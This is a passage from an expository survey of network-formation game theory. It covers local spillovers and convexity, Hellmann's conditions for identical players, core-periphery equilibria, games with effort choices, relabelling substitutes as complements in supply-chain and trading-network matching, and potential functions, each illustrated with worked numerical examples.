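*A note on local spillovers, convexity, and the strategic substitutes property* (Billand, Bravard and Sarangi, 2013) keeps the local-spillover payoff but combines convexity with strategic substitutes. A player's own further links make a link more attractive to her, while her partner's further links make it less attractive. In the notation above, A never falls and B never rises. The paper proves that a pairwise stable network always exists and gives a condition under which a pairwise Nash stable network exists. The working paper, *Local Spillovers, Convexity and the Strategic Substitutes Property in Networks* (Sarangi, Billand and Bravard), adds that the existence proof characterises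 one such equilibrium network.

One way to see that a pairwise stable network exists is to divide the players into separate groups and link everyone within each group.

1. In a group of s players, every link is worth A(s − 2) + B(s − 2) − c to both of its players. Form the largest group for which this is not negative. If no group of two or more qualifies, leave one player on her own.
2. Do the same with the remaining players until none are left. Later groups are never larger than earlier ones.
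3. Nobody wants to cut a single link, because of how the group sizes were chosen.
4. Take a group of s and a later group of t, so t is at most s. The group of s could have taken in another player but didn't, so A(s − 1) + B(s − 1) is below c. A link between the groups is worth A(t − 1) + B(s − 1) − c to the player from the later group. Convexity implies that this is no higher than A(s − 1) + B(s − 1) − c, so she refuses.

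For example, suppose there are seven players and a link between i and j is worth 1.4 + nᵢ − 2nⱼ to i after costs. Each link is worth 0.4 in a group of three and −0.6 in a group of four, so the players form two groups of three and leave one player out. Any member of a group would gain 3.4 by linking with the player left out, but that player would lose 2.6.

This network is not pairwise Nash stable, because a player in a group of three loses 0.4 by cutting one link but then gains 0.6 by cutting the other, for a net gain of 0.2. Pairwise Nash stability therefore needs a further condition. The connections model fails the convexity assumption, because a player's own links never make each other more valuable in that model.

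### Identical players and the signs of marginal values

Hellmann's paper on homogeneous societies drops these formulas and keeps only the assumption that players are identical: a player's payoff depends on her position in the network and not on her name. This alone doesn't guarantee a stable network. In one of his examples, five players go round in a circle:

- Two players are linked and get 1 each. One of them links with a third player and now gets 2, while the third player's payoff rises from 0 to 1.
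- The remaining two players link, and each goes from 0 to 1. This lowers the payoffs of the other three to −2 for the one in the middle and −1 for each of the others.
- The middle player cuts a link, which raises her payoff to −1. Two separate links are left, and all four linked players get −1.
- One of them cuts her link and gets 0, which leaves a single link, as at the start.

Hellmann therefore adds conditions on the signs of marginal values. Besides ordinal strategic complements, under which other players' links never make a wanted link unwanted, these are:

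- **Ordinal convexity:** a link a player wants stays wanted when she adds other links of her own.
- **κ-link monotonicity:** a link she wants stays wanted when she adds one more link of her own and other players add κ links among themselves.
- **Weak preference for prominence:** if all of j's neighbours are also neighbours of k, anyone who would want a link with j would also want one with k.
- **Strong preference for prominence:** the same holds whenever k has at least as many links as j, whoever their neighbours are.
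- **Anonymous convexity:** if a player wants her link with k, so would anyone with at least as many links as she has.
- **Independence of network position:** a player who wants a link with one person wants a link with everyone.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical players, ordinal complements and κ-link monotonicity, with κ equal to half the number of players, rounded down, minus 1 | The empty or the complete network is pairwise Nash stable |
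| Identical players, ordinal convexity and weak preference for prominence | Some dominant group is pairwise Nash stable, possibly the empty or the complete network |
| Strong preference for prominence and anonymous convexity, with no indifference | Every pairwise stable network is a nested split graph |
| Ordinal convexity and independence of network position, with no indifference | Every pairwise stable network is a dominant group |

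The value of κ comes from counting links. In the complete network with n players, each player has n − 1 links, and the other players have (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 links among themselves, or (n − 2)/2 for each of her own. If that many links between others make up for one more of her own, a link worth forming in the empty network is also worth keeping in the complete one.

With ten players, κ is 4. In an example adapted from Hellmann, a link is worth a + n₋ᵢ − r(nᵢ + ½) to player i after costs. Here n₋ᵢ counts the links between other players, each of which raises the value by 1, and nᵢ counts player i's other links, each of which lowers it by r. If r = 4, a link is worth a − 2 in the empty network and a + 2 in the complete one, so at least one of the two networks is stable whatever a is. If r = 5, the values are a − 2.5 and a − 6.5, so neither network is stable when a is between 2.5 and 6.5.

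Since κ grows with the number of players, Hellmann concludes that ordinal complements alone are enough in very large societies. This conclusion holds only if the effect of a player's own links doesn't also grow. In this example, the result fails for some a whenever r exceeds (n − 1)/2.

To see that a stable dominant group exists, start with the complete network and remove players from the group one at a time until no member gains by cutting any of her links. Suppose this happens when s members remain. An outsider then doesn't want a link with any of them. If she did, she would want one with every member, because they are all equally prominent, and ordinal convexity implies that she would keep them all. But then nobody in the group of s + 1 would have gained by cutting links, and the removals would have stopped there. She doesn't want a link with another outsider either, since outsiders are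 less prominent than members.

This argument doesn't need strategic complements, which Goyal and Joshi used to show that playing-the-field games have a pairwise Nash stable network. Hellmann's theorem therefore also covers cases such as the three firms, where rivals' collaborations are substitutes.

The proof for nested split graphs is shorter. Suppose Ana is linked with Carla, and Ben has at least as many links as Ana but is not linked with Carla. Carla wants a link with Ana, so by strong preference for prominence she also wants one with Ben. Ana wants a link with Carla, so by anonymous convexity Ben wants one with her too. Ben and Carla would therefore link, so the network is not stable.

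Both conditions follow from ordinal convexity and ordinal complements if the payoff has the local-spillover form. Hellmann also proves them for payoffs based on Katz–Bonacich centrality, provided the weight δ on each step of a walk is below 1/(n − 1)², or about 0.012 with ten players. This bound ensures that a partner's number of links matters more than anything further away.

In the connections model, players are identical, but they need not prefer prominent partners. With d = 0.8 and c = 0.5, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla form a path with Ben in the middle, and Dev has no links. Ana would gain 0.30 by linking with Dev but lose 0.34 by linking with Carla, although Carla is more prominent. Stable networks also need not have the predicted shapes. With d = 0.5 and c = 0.55, a ring of five players is stable, but it is not a nested split graph because no two players' neighbourhoods are nested.

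### Copying another player's links

Arieli and colleagues obtain a sharper prediction for payoffs based on counts of walks. In their game, a link forms if either player offers to pay for it. They prove that every Nash equilibrium network is a core-periphery network, also called an interlinked star, in which two players are linked exactly when at least one of them is in the core. The core can be empty, which gives the empty network, or include everyone, which gives the complete network.

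The proof works by having one player copy another's link. Suppose Ana pays for a link with Carla, Ben isn't linked with Carla, and adding her would give Ben all of Ana's neighbours. Each walk from Ana that uses her link with Carla can be paired with its own walk from Ben that uses the new link and is at most as long. At least one of Ben's walks through the new link is left unpaired. Shorter walks count at least as much as longer ones, so the link would be worth more to Ben than it is to Ana. Since Ana finds it worth its cost, Ben gains by adding it. The same argument works if Ben copies several links at once, even if different players pay for the originals.

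It leaves only two possibilities:

- Somebody pays for a link to each player. Anyone who isn't linked with everyone could then copy the links she lacks, so in equilibrium the network is complete.
- Nobody pays for a link to some player, say Dev, who therefore pays for all of Dev's own links. Everyone else must be linked with the players Dev pays to reach, or they would gain by copying Dev. These players are the core. If two players outside the core were linked, Dev would gain by copying the links that outsiders pay for, so there are no such links.

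Walk counts are supermodular in the links a player pays for, but that alone doesn't imply the result. Arieli and colleagues give an example with four players, in which each player gets z^α minus the cost of the links she pays for, where z is the number of her neighbours who have more than one neighbour themselves. Let α = 1.5 and let each link cost c = 1.8. Then a triangle in which each of three players pays for one link, with the fourth player isolated, is an equilibrium without a core. Each player in the triangle gets 1.03, and would get 1 by cutting the link she pays for. The fourth player would have to pay for all three of her links, which would bring her 5.20 and cost 5.40.

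To find which core sizes are possible with linear costs, it is enough to consider a peripheral player who pays for her links with all k core players. She must not gain by cutting all of them, nor by adding links with all the other peripheral players. Supermodularity ensures that if these extreme changes don't pay, smaller ones don't either. For Katz–Bonacich centrality with n players, write m = n − k for the number of peripheral players and r = m − 1 for the number of links she could add. Her benefit is

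Bₖ = δk(1 + δm) / (1 − δ(k − 1) − δ²km),

and if she linked with everyone it would be

Aₖ = (δ(k + r) + δ²r(k + 1)) / (1 − δk − δ²r(k + 1)).

An equilibrium with a core of k players, where k is between 1 and n − 2, exists if and only if

(Aₖ − Bₖ)/r ≤ c ≤ Bₖ/k.

For ten players and δ = 0.1, these formulas and the corresponding conditions for the empty and complete networks give:

| Core size | Link costs at which an equilibrium exists | Total payoff at c = 0.2 |
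|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty network) | 0.121 or more | 0 |
| 1 (star) | 0.153 to 0.209 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.199 to 0.243 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 0.269 to 0.288 | – |
| 10 (complete network) | up to 1.327 | 81 |

No other core size is possible at this δ. At c = 0.2 there are four kinds of equilibrium network, so the theorem restricts the network's shape but doesn't determine the size of the core. Total payoff varies greatly across them, because the number of long walks grows quickly as links are added.

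Arieli and colleagues prove that the network with the highest total payoff is always either empty or complete. The proof again has one player copy another's links. If a nonempty network has the highest total payoff, cutting links cannot raise that total, and connecting one player to all of another's neighbours would raise it if any of those links were missing. So anyone with a link must be linked to everyone.

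In the connections model, copying someone's link may add little value because the copier may already benefit from it indirectly. A link with Carla is worth 0.80 to Ben before costs, but only 0.16 to Ana if she already reaches Carla through a link with Ben. The welfare result also fails, since a star has the highest total payoff over a range of link costs.

### When players also choose an effort

In many settings people choose both their connections and how hard to work, and each choice affects the other. *Games on Endogenous Networks*, by Evan Sadler and Benjamin Golub, lets player i choose an action sᵢ, such as an effort, and gives her the payoff

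vᵢ(s) + Σ g(sᵢ, sⱼ), summing over her neighbours j.

The first term can depend on everyone's actions in any way, but not on the network. A link's value depends only on the actions of the two players it joins. An outcome is stable if no player gains by changing her action with the network held fixed, and the network is pairwise stable with actions held fixed. To rule out ties, Sadler and Golub also require that players strictly prefer the links they keep.

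They then impose two conditions on the sign of g. One is about the partner's action: spillovers are positive if a link that a player wants stays wanted when her partner's action is higher, and negative if it stays wanted when that action is lower. The other is about her own action: actions and links are complements if a link she wants stays wanted when her own action is higher, and substitutes if it stays wanted when her own action is lower. This gives four cases:

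| | Positive spillovers | Negative spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and links are complements | Nested split graph; players with more links take higher actions | Ordered overlapping cliques |
| Actions and links are substitutes | Ordered overlapping cliques | Nested split graph; players with more links take lower actions |

In ordered overlapping cliques, players can be ranked by their actions so that if two players are linked, all those ranked between them are linked to both and to each other. This structure arises because the most attractive partners are also the choosiest. If a choosy player accepts an unattractive one, she also accepts anyone more attractive, and anyone less choosy also accepts the unattractive player.

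Sadler and Golub use this to explain the case of the college freshmen, who were cadets at the US Air Force Academy. Studying leaves less time for friends, so effort and links are substitutes, while a hard-working friend is more useful. In their example, a link between cadets i and j is worth sᵢ(sⱼ − sᵢ/2) to cadet i, so a cadet wants only friends who work at least half as hard. They compare three groups of five cadets:

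| Abilities in the group | Stable network | Effort of the low-ability cadets |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Complete | 5.5 |
| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Complete | 6 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | Two separate cliques | 4 |

Replacing one middling cadet with a strong one helps the weak cadets, but replacing both splits the group, because strong cadets who make an effort of 9 reject friends who make an effort of 4. The complete network is also stable when both are replaced, and the weak cadets' effort would be 6.5 in it, but cadets who start as strangers and add links one at a time don't reach it. This suggests that a designed group could still work if someone helped the cadets form friendships across abilities.

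Competition for status is an example of complements with negative spillovers. Suppose a friend is worth 1 to a person, minus 0.6 for every unit by which the friend outspends her. In the highest equilibrium, each member of a clique of k people spends 0.6(k − 1) more than someone without friends. Each member of a clique of four therefore outspends a friendless fifth person by 1.8. The four would accept her as a friend, but the friendship would be worth 1 − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.08 to her, so she refuses.

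Sadler and Golub guarantee a stable outcome only in the two cases that lead to nested split graphs. They also require that players never want to lower their actions because others raise theirs, and that, with actions fixed, adding links never makes a player stop wanting another link. The proof applies Tarski's theorem to networks and actions together, after reversing the order of actions in the case with substitutes and negative spillovers.

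A two-player example shows that a stable outcome may not exist with positive spillovers and substitutes. If the players aren't linked, both choose action 1, and a link is then worth 1/4 to each, so they form it. Once linked, both choose action 0, which makes the link worth −1/4, so they cut it.

The results about shape also hold for more general payoffs if players agree on who is the more desirable partner and a player's wish for links rises or falls steadily with her own desirability. In the connections model, players don't agree on who is more desirable. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla form one path and Dev, Eva and Finn another, with d = 0.8 and c = 0.5. Ana wants a link with Finn but not with Carla, whom she already reaches through Ben. For the same reason, Dev wants a link with Carla but not with Finn.

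### Help from neighbours and congestion from everyone

Efforts can also create interactions of both signs. Hiller (2020), in *A Simple Model of Network Formation with Congestion Effects*, studies identical players who benefit from their neighbours' efforts but suffer from everyone's. Criminals learn from their associates, for example, but compete with all other criminals for opportunities. A player with effort xᵢ and nᵢ links gets

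αxᵢ − ½(β + γ)xᵢ² + λxᵢYᵢ − γxᵢZᵢ − c·nᵢ,

where Yᵢ is her neighbours' total effort and Zᵢ is the total effort of all other players, including her neighbours. Hiller assumes that λ ≥ γ ≥ 0, so a neighbour's effort helps at least as much as it hurts, and that β > (n − 1)λ, which keeps efforts finite. When two players form a link, both adjust their efforts to it while everyone else's efforts stay fixed.

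For four players with α = β = 10 and λ = γ = 1, a link with Ben is worth 0.533 to Ana before costs if nobody else is linked. If Ben is already linked with Carla, he works harder, which raises the value to 0.577, so the link between Ben and Carla is a complement to Ana's. If Carla is linked with Dev instead, they both work harder and add to the congestion, which lowers the value to 0.517, so their link is a substitute for Ana's.

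Hiller proves that every equilibrium network is nevertheless a nested split graph, in which players with more links also make more effort. Players who make more effort gain more from another link and are better partners for everyone else. Congestion lowers the value of links but doesn't reverse this ranking as long as λ is at least γ. Hiller cites estimates by König and colleagues for research collaborations between firms, which satisfy this condition.

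An equilibrium always exists, because the range of costs at which the complete network is an equilibrium overlaps with the range for the empty one. In the four-player example, the complete network is an equilibrium if a link costs at most 0.714, and the empty network is one if it costs at least 0.533.

In the connections model, the first part of this ranking fails. Well-connected players there gain less from a further link.

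Hiller also asks which network and efforts a planner would choose to maximise the total payoff. The best network is again a nested split graph if its cost depends only on the number of links. Without congestion and with a constant cost per link, the best network is either empty or complete. With strong congestion, where γ can exceed λ, a star can be best, as in Hiller's example with three players.

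Players may work too much or too little. In one equilibrium of a six-player example, the network is a star. The central player ignores the benefit to her five neighbours, so she makes an effort of 1.28 when 1.44 would be best for the group given that network. The others ignore the congestion they cause for each other, so they each make an effort of 1.10, slightly above the best level of 1.09.

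## Reversing the order of some choices to turn substitutes into complements

Whether two choices are complements or substitutes depends on which of each player's actions we treat as the higher one. Suppose Ana and Ben are going camping, and each can bring a tent. Carrying a tent lowers a player's payoff by 1, and both players gain 3 if there is at least one tent. Bringing a tent therefore changes Ana's payoff by 2 if Ben brings none and by −1 if he brings one. The tents are substitutes, with an interaction of −1 − 2 = −3.

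Now let Ben's higher action be leaving his tent at home. When he switches to leaving it, Ana's gain from bringing hers rises from −1 to 2. Ben's gain from leaving his tent at home is −2 if Ana brings none and 1 if she brings one, so it also rises by 3. The choices are now complements, although nothing about the trip has changed.

The same method works for the two firms that choose quantities. When firm 2 raises its quantity from 2 units to 4, firm 1's best quantity falls from 4 to 3. If we instead measure firm 2's choice by how far its quantity is below 10 units, that measure falls from 8 to 6, so the two choices now move in the same direction.

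### Relabelling a whole network

Relabelling fails if Carla can also bring a tent. To turn Ana's and Ben's tents into complements, we have to relabel exactly one of them, and the same goes for Ben's and Carla's. Ana's and Carla's tents are then either both relabelled or both unchanged, so they remain substitutes.

Neary works out when a relabelling exists for a whole network of players, each with a lower action a and a higher action b. The cross-effect of player j on player i, written Δᵢⱼ, is how their two actions interact in i's payoff when i's other neighbours keep their actions fixed. Δᵢⱼ can differ from Δⱼᵢ, and two players are neighbours if at least one of these effects is not always zero.

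Let rᵢ be 1 if we swap the names of player i's actions and 0 if we don't. Neary's lemma is that the relabelling multiplies Δᵢⱼ by

(−1)^(rᵢ + rⱼ).

The proof writes the cross-effect as four payoffs, with i's action first and j's second:

Δᵢⱼ = [uᵢ(b, b) − uᵢ(a, b)] − [uᵢ(b, a) − uᵢ(a, a)].

Swapping i's labels reverses the order of the terms inside each bracket, and swapping j's labels exchanges the two brackets. Either swap alone multiplies the cross-effect by −1, and doing both leaves it unchanged. Swapping a third player's labels changes only which of that player's actions goes with which value of Δᵢⱼ.

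To turn a game of substitutes into one of complements, we therefore have to relabel exactly one player in every pair of neighbours. This is possible exactly when the network is bipartite, meaning that the players can be split into two groups so that neighbours are always in different groups. If the network is bipartite, we can relabel everyone in one group. Conversely, if some relabelling works, the relabelled players form one group and the remaining players form the other. A network is bipartite exactly when it has no cycle with an odd number of players, such as the triangle of campers.

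Relabelling does not change which outcomes are equilibria. The relabelled game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomised choices, so every game of substitutes with two actions per player on a bipartite network has one too. Neary adds that methods for finding all the equilibria of games with complements might also work for these games. The argument also extends to more than two actions, provided that each player's actions have a complete order that we can reverse.

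Neary also proves the converse: on every network that isn't bipartite, some game of substitutes has no pure equilibrium. In a triangle, we can arrange the players in a circle and give each of them 0 for action a and the following payoffs for action b:

| Player before her | Player after her | Payoff from b |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1.5 |
| a | b | 0.5 |
| b | a | −0.5 |
| b | b | −1.5 |

Each player has less reason to play b when either of the others plays b, but the preceding player's action matters more, so each player wants to do the opposite of the preceding player. If Ana plays b, then Ben plays a and Carla plays b, but then Ana wants to play a. Starting with Ana playing a leads to the same contradiction.

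Longer odd cycles work the same way. Neary gives each player on the cycle payoffs in which the player before them counts for more than all their other neighbours combined. Players off the cycle get payoffs that make them prefer action a whatever the others do.

The theorem covers only what follows from the network's structure, so particular games on an odd cycle can still have an equilibrium. For example, the three campers are in equilibrium whenever exactly one of them brings a tent.

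### Fixed signs of both kinds

Relabelling can also help when some pairs of players are complements and others are substitutes. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, study games in which each action xᵢ is +1 or −1 and player i gets

hᵢxᵢ + xᵢ Σ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, summing over all other players j.

The number hᵢ is player i's own bias towards one of the actions. She wants to match player j if the weight Wᵢⱼ is positive and to differ from j if it is negative.

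A network is structurally balanced if the players form two camps, with no negative weights inside a camp and no positive weights between camps. Swapping the action labels +1 and −1 for everyone in one camp then makes every weight positive or zero. Vanelli and colleagues prove that no relabelling does this if the network isn't balanced. In a balanced network, a pure equilibrium exists, and from any starting point some sequence of best responses leads to one. If nobody has a bias, one equilibrium has everyone in the first camp playing +1 and everyone in the second playing −1.

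When each pair's two weights have the same sign, a network is balanced if and only if every cycle contains an even number of negative pairs. For example, a triangle with two negative pairs is balanced, but a triangle with one or three is not.

If one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, relabelling cannot make their choices complements for both, because it either flips the sign of both cross-effects or leaves both unchanged. In the trading example of Jackson and Watts, links 23 and 34 have an interaction of 2 for player 2 and −10 for player 3, and relabelling one of the links changes these values to −2 and 10. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) calls the two types of player conformists and rebels.

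An equilibrium may exist even if only part of the network is balanced. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each want to dress like the other two. Carla also wants to dress like Dev, but Dev wants to dress differently from Carla. Carla and Dev on their own would have no pure equilibrium. But if all weights have size 1 and nobody has a bias, Carla prefers matching both Ana and Ben to matching Dev, so there is an equilibrium in which the three friends dress alike and Dev dresses differently.

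Vanelli and colleagues prove a general version. Take a balanced group in which the two camps play opposite actions. The whole game has an equilibrium in which the group keeps these actions if two conditions hold. First, for each member, the total size of her weights inside the group, plus her bias if it favours her action or minus it if it doesn't, is at least the total size of her weights outside the group. Second, the remaining players have an equilibrium among themselves when the group's actions are fixed. If Carla gave Dev a weight of 3, the first condition would fail. She would always copy Dev, Dev would always avoid her style, and there would be no pure equilibrium.

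### Links as yes-or-no choices

A link is a choice between two actions, so we can reverse their order by treating the network without the link as the higher option. If we reverse the order for exactly one of two links, their interaction changes sign.

Reversing choices works for a message that can travel by either of two routes, s–a–t and s–b–t. Let the payoff be 1 if the message can get through and 0 if it can't. Whichever other links are present, two links on the same route are complements or don't interact, and two links on different routes are substitutes or don't interact. Reversing both links of one route therefore makes the payoff supermodular. It remains supermodular when link costs are added, so the fast algorithms for supermodular payoffs can find the best set of links. With a third route, one link from each route gives three pairs of substitutes, and any reversal leaves at least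 one of those pairs as substitutes.

Reversing choices fails for a similar reason in the game of Arieli and colleagues, where one offer is enough to form a link. For Ana, an offer to Ben complements both Ben's offer to Carla and Carla's offer to Ben, because either one extends her walks. We would therefore have to reverse all three offers or none. But for Ben and Carla, their offers to each other are substitutes, so we would have to reverse exactly one of those two.

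In the connections model, no set of reversals makes all the links complements, because a third link switches the sign of the interaction between two others. With d = 0.8, the interaction of links 12 and 23 for Ana is 0.64 without link 13 and −0.64 with it. Reversing either 12 or 23 makes these values −0.64 and 0.64. Reversing both leaves them unchanged, and reversing 13 changes only which value goes with its higher option. The interaction therefore takes both signs under all eight combinations of reversed and unreversed links.

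We could instead reverse link 12 only in networks that contain link 13, which would fix the sign for this pair. But adding link 13 would then also change the label of link 12, so adding that one link would change two choices in the relabelled game.

### Buying and selling in supply chains

Reversing an order does work when firms buy from suppliers and sell to customers. *Stability in Supply Chain Networks* (Ostrovsky 2005, a working paper published in a journal in 2008) studies networks of contracts, each of which specifies a seller, a buyer, a unit of a good and a price. Goods flow in one direction, so no firm can be its own indirect supplier. A firm cares only about its own contracts, which rules out effects like that of link 23 on Ana.

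Ostrovsky makes two assumptions about each firm:

- **Same-side substitutability:** when more suppliers become available, the firm still rejects every supplier it rejected before. The same holds for customers.
- **Cross-side complementarity:** when more suppliers become available, the firm keeps every customer it had chosen. When more customers become available, it keeps every supplier it had chosen.

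A miller can grind one tonne of wheat at a cost of 1. One farmer will sell the wheat for 4 and another for 5, and supplying it costs each farmer 3. A baker will pay 8 for the flour, which is worth 10 to the baker. For the miller, the two possible wheat purchases are substitutes for each other, but each is a complement to the sale of flour.

Pairwise stability is too weak a test here. If there are no contracts, the miller won't buy wheat without a customer and can't sell flour without wheat, so no single contract forms. Ostrovsky therefore uses chain stability. A network is chain stable if no firm wants to drop any of its contracts and there is no chain of new contracts that every firm involved would want to sign. In a chain, the buyer in each contract is the seller in the next. Firms may drop old contracts when they sign new ones. The empty network is not chain stable, because a farmer, the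 miller and the baker would all want to sign the chain of contracts linking them.

We can't turn the miller's three contracts into complements by reversing some of them, because they form a triangle with one negative pair. Ostrovsky's proof instead treats each possible contract as two separate offers, one to sell and one to buy. In every round, each firm looks at the offers it has received and makes the offers it would now like the other side to accept. The process can start with every offer to buy and no offers to sell:

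| Round | Offers to sell | Offers to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Miller to both farmers, baker to miller |
| 1 | Both farmers | Miller to both farmers, baker to miller |
| 2 | Both farmers, miller | Miller to the cheaper farmer, baker to miller |
| 3 | No change | No change |

A contract forms if both of its offers are present at the end, so the cheaper farmer supplies the miller and the miller supplies the baker.

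Ostrovsky reverses the order for offers to buy, so that a set of offers is higher if it contains more offers to sell and fewer offers to buy. A firm that receives a higher set has more suppliers and fewer customers to choose from, so it becomes more willing to sell to any given customer and less willing to buy from any given supplier. It therefore makes more offers to sell and fewer to buy, which is again a higher set. Without the reversal, the process wouldn't preserve the order, because the cheaper farmer's offer to sell makes the miller withdraw the offer to buy from the other farmer.

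In Vanelli and colleagues' terms, offers to sell and offers to buy form two camps. An offer encourages further offers of its own kind along the chain and discourages offers of the other kind.

Tarski's theorem then gives a smallest and a largest fixed point. Starting with all offers to buy leads to the chain stable network that is best for suppliers of basic inputs and worst for final consumers, while starting with all offers to sell leads to the one that is best for final consumers and worst for those suppliers. In the miller's case, both starting points lead to the same network. If another supplier of basic inputs enters, then in both of these extreme networks the existing suppliers of basic inputs do no better than before and final consumers do no worse. Firms in the middle of the chain may gain or lose, and they may prefer another chain stable network to either extreme.

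The assumptions exclude firms with large fixed costs, since such a firm might refuse one customer but accept ten at the same price. They also generally exclude complementary inputs, but Ostrovsky shows how to include one case. Suppose buyers need inputs from two types of seller. Buyers regard sellers of the same type as substitutes and sellers of different types as complements, while sellers regard buyers as substitutes. Both assumptions hold if we place the buyers in the middle of a supply chain, with one type of seller upstream and the other downstream. This reverses the direction of the second type's contracts in the model, so the buyers' purchases from those sellers count as sales.

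### Trade in any direction, with prices

Many markets have no fixed direction of trade. Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *Stability and Competitive Equilibrium in Trading Networks*, give the example of used cars. Franchised dealers in the United States sold 15.6 million of them in 2011, including 6.9 million to other dealers. Such a market may have no stable outcome if firms can't freely choose how much to pay each other. Hatfield and colleagues prove that when firms can, a stable outcome exists on any network, provided that every firm's preferences meet Ostrovsky's two conditions, which together they call full substitutability.

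Their proof reverses every sale by treating it as a choice about whether to keep the good. Suppose a dealer has one car, which is worth 5 to her, and a second would add 1. Before payments, her cars are worth 5 to her if she neither buys nor sells, 6 if she only buys one, 0 if she only sells one and 5 if she does both. The interaction of buying and selling is 5 − 6 − 0 + 5 = 4, so they are complements. If we replace the choice to sell with the choice to keep, the interaction of buying and keeping is 6 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −4. These choices are substitutes because both leave her with more cars.

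The proof applies this to the whole market by treating each possible trade as a worker whom either the buyer or the seller can hire. If the buyer hires the worker, the trade takes place, and if the seller does, it doesn't. Firm i values a set of workers W at

vᵢ(W) = uᵢ(its purchases in W and its sales not in W).

Every firm then treats all workers as substitutes, so an older theorem by Kelso and Crawford guarantees that this labour market has an equilibrium. The equilibrium wages are the prices of the trades.

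Substitutes alone did not guarantee a stable network in Hellmann's three-player example. Wages help because raising one worker's wage never makes a firm stop wanting to hire another worker whose wage hasn't changed. An auction can therefore start from low wages and only raise them until each worker has one employer. The wages move in a single direction, though the sets of trades need not.

Any competitive equilibrium also gives a stable outcome, in which no group of firms wants to add new trades. *Chain stability in trading networks* (Kominers, Hatfield and colleagues, 2021) shows that under full substitutability, checking chains of trades is enough to establish stability, as in Ostrovsky's model.

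Full substitutability fails for a bakery that makes white and brown bread but has limited capacity. A new customer for brown bread may lead it to bake less white bread and buy less white flour. Hatfield and colleagues prove that whenever one firm's preferences violate full substitutability, the other firms can have fully substitutable preferences for which no stable outcome exists.

### When contracts on the same side are complements

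A fixed cost makes a firm more willing to serve one customer if it also serves another, which reverses one of the signs that Ostrovsky's order relies on. Rostek and Yoder (2020), in *Matching with Complementary Contracts*, consider the case where all contracts are complements for everyone. They allow a player's payoff to depend on other players' contracts, as long as these never make her reject a contract she would otherwise choose.

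The procedure starts with all possible contracts. Everyone chooses her best set from those that involve her, taking the other contracts as given, and any contract that somebody rejects is removed. This repeats until nobody rejects anything. Removing contracts never makes a rejected one attractive again, so the map from available to accepted contracts preserves order without reversing the order of any choices. The process ends at the map's largest fixed point, which is the only stable outcome.

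Stability here means that no player wants to drop any group of her contracts and no group of players wants to add several contracts at once. In Goyal and Joshi's three-player public-good example with c = 6, both the empty and the complete network are pairwise stable, but only the complete one is stable in this stronger sense, because from the empty network the three players would add all three links together. With c = 7.2, a player in the complete network gets 8.1 but would get 8.5 without her two links. Each player would therefore drop both her links, and the empty network is the only stable one.

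Rostek and Yoder apply this to a social media site where users choose how long to browse. Each connection brings a user more posts per hour, so she spends more time on the site, which makes another connection more valuable to her.

They also extend the result to contracts with payments, and illustrate it with three firms that can each license a patent to a new competitor. The licences would lower the competitor's unit cost by 10, 2 and 5. The procedure starts with all three licences and removes the first, then the second, leaving only the third. Total profits would be highest with no licences, but the third firm and the competitor ignore the losses their agreement causes the other two firms.

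The stable outcome can be inefficient even if contracts affect only the people who sign them. In another of Rostek and Yoder's examples, two players can sign contracts a, b and c. Both would be better off with all three than with a alone, but player 1 would then drop b and player 2 would drop c, so they sign only a. *Multilateral matching with scale economies* (2023) shows that inefficiency arises only in this way when all contracts are complements. If another outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, at least one player would not keep to it.

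Reversing the order of some choices lets this theory apply to the opposite of Ostrovsky's assumptions. In *Matching to two sides*, Chao Huang (2025) considers people who choose between two sides, such as rival alliances or delivery platforms. Contracts with the same side are complements, and contracts with opposite sides are substitutes, so reversing the order of choices on one side makes all contracts complements. Huang transforms the problem into Rostek and Yoder's model to prove that a stable outcome exists when payments are possible.

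Without payments, Huang finds a stable outcome by running the rejection procedure on each side in turn. In one example, Eva and Finn each choose between a left and a right side. Eva prefers two contracts on the left to one on the right, while Finn prefers two on the right to one on the left. Both first accept the left's contracts, but Finn leaves when the right's contracts become available. One organisation on the left wants both workers or neither, so it drops Eva. She then has no use for her other contract on the left and joins the right too. From one stage to the next, contracts on the left only disappear and those on the right only accumulate, so the procedure must end.

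The theorem of Hatfield and colleagues about violations of full substitutability doesn't contradict these results because, as Rostek and Yoder point out, it combines one firm's complements with substitutes for everyone else. Suppose firm F wants to hire Gina and Hugo together, but neither alone. Firm G wants one worker and prefers Gina. Gina would rather work for F and Hugo for G, and each can take only one job. If F employs both, Hugo leaves for G, and F lets Gina go. G then replaces Hugo with Gina, and F can hire both again. In this example, F's two contracts are complements, everyone else's are substitutes, and no outcome is stable.

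## Potential functions: replacing monotonicity with symmetry

Relabelling choices does not help when a third link reverses the sign of an interaction. A potential function avoids this problem because it does not rely on signs. It assigns each network a single number, which rises whenever those who decide on a link make a change they want. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential functions for games in general in 1996.

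The connections model with three players, d = 0.8 and c = 0.5 has a function of this kind. The two players involved both want a link if it is the first or second in the network, and neither wants it if it is the third. Let F be 0 for the empty network, 1 for a single link, 2 for a path and 1 for the complete network. Every change that players want raises F by 1, even though adding link 13 reverses the sign of the interaction between links 12 and 23 for Ana.

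Since there are finitely many networks, F reaches its maximum at some network. No change to that network raises F, so nobody wants to make one and the network is stable. F also rises at every step of an improving path, so the path can't return to its starting point. Players who make wanted changes one at a time therefore always end in a stable network, whatever the order. The trading example of Jackson and Watts has no such function, because four wanted changes lead back to the original network.

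Jackson reports a converse that he and Watts proved. If there are no cycles, some function F ranks every two networks that differ by one link according to which of them players would move to. This requires that nobody is ever indifferent, as an example in Chakrabarti and Gilles (2005), *Network Potentials*, shows. Suppose players would move from {12, 13} to {12}, then to {12, 23} and then to the complete network, and would make no other changes. F would have to be higher for the complete network than for {12, 13}. But these two networks differ only by link 23, and players 2 and 3 wouldn't add it because they are indifferent about it.

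The converse also gives no way of finding F other than checking for cycles. For that we need conditions on the payoffs.

### Payoffs on which both ends of a link agree

Chakrabarti and Gilles call a function ω an exact network potential if, for every link ij in every network g,

ω(g) − ω(g − ij) = mᵢ(ij, g) = mⱼ(ij, g).

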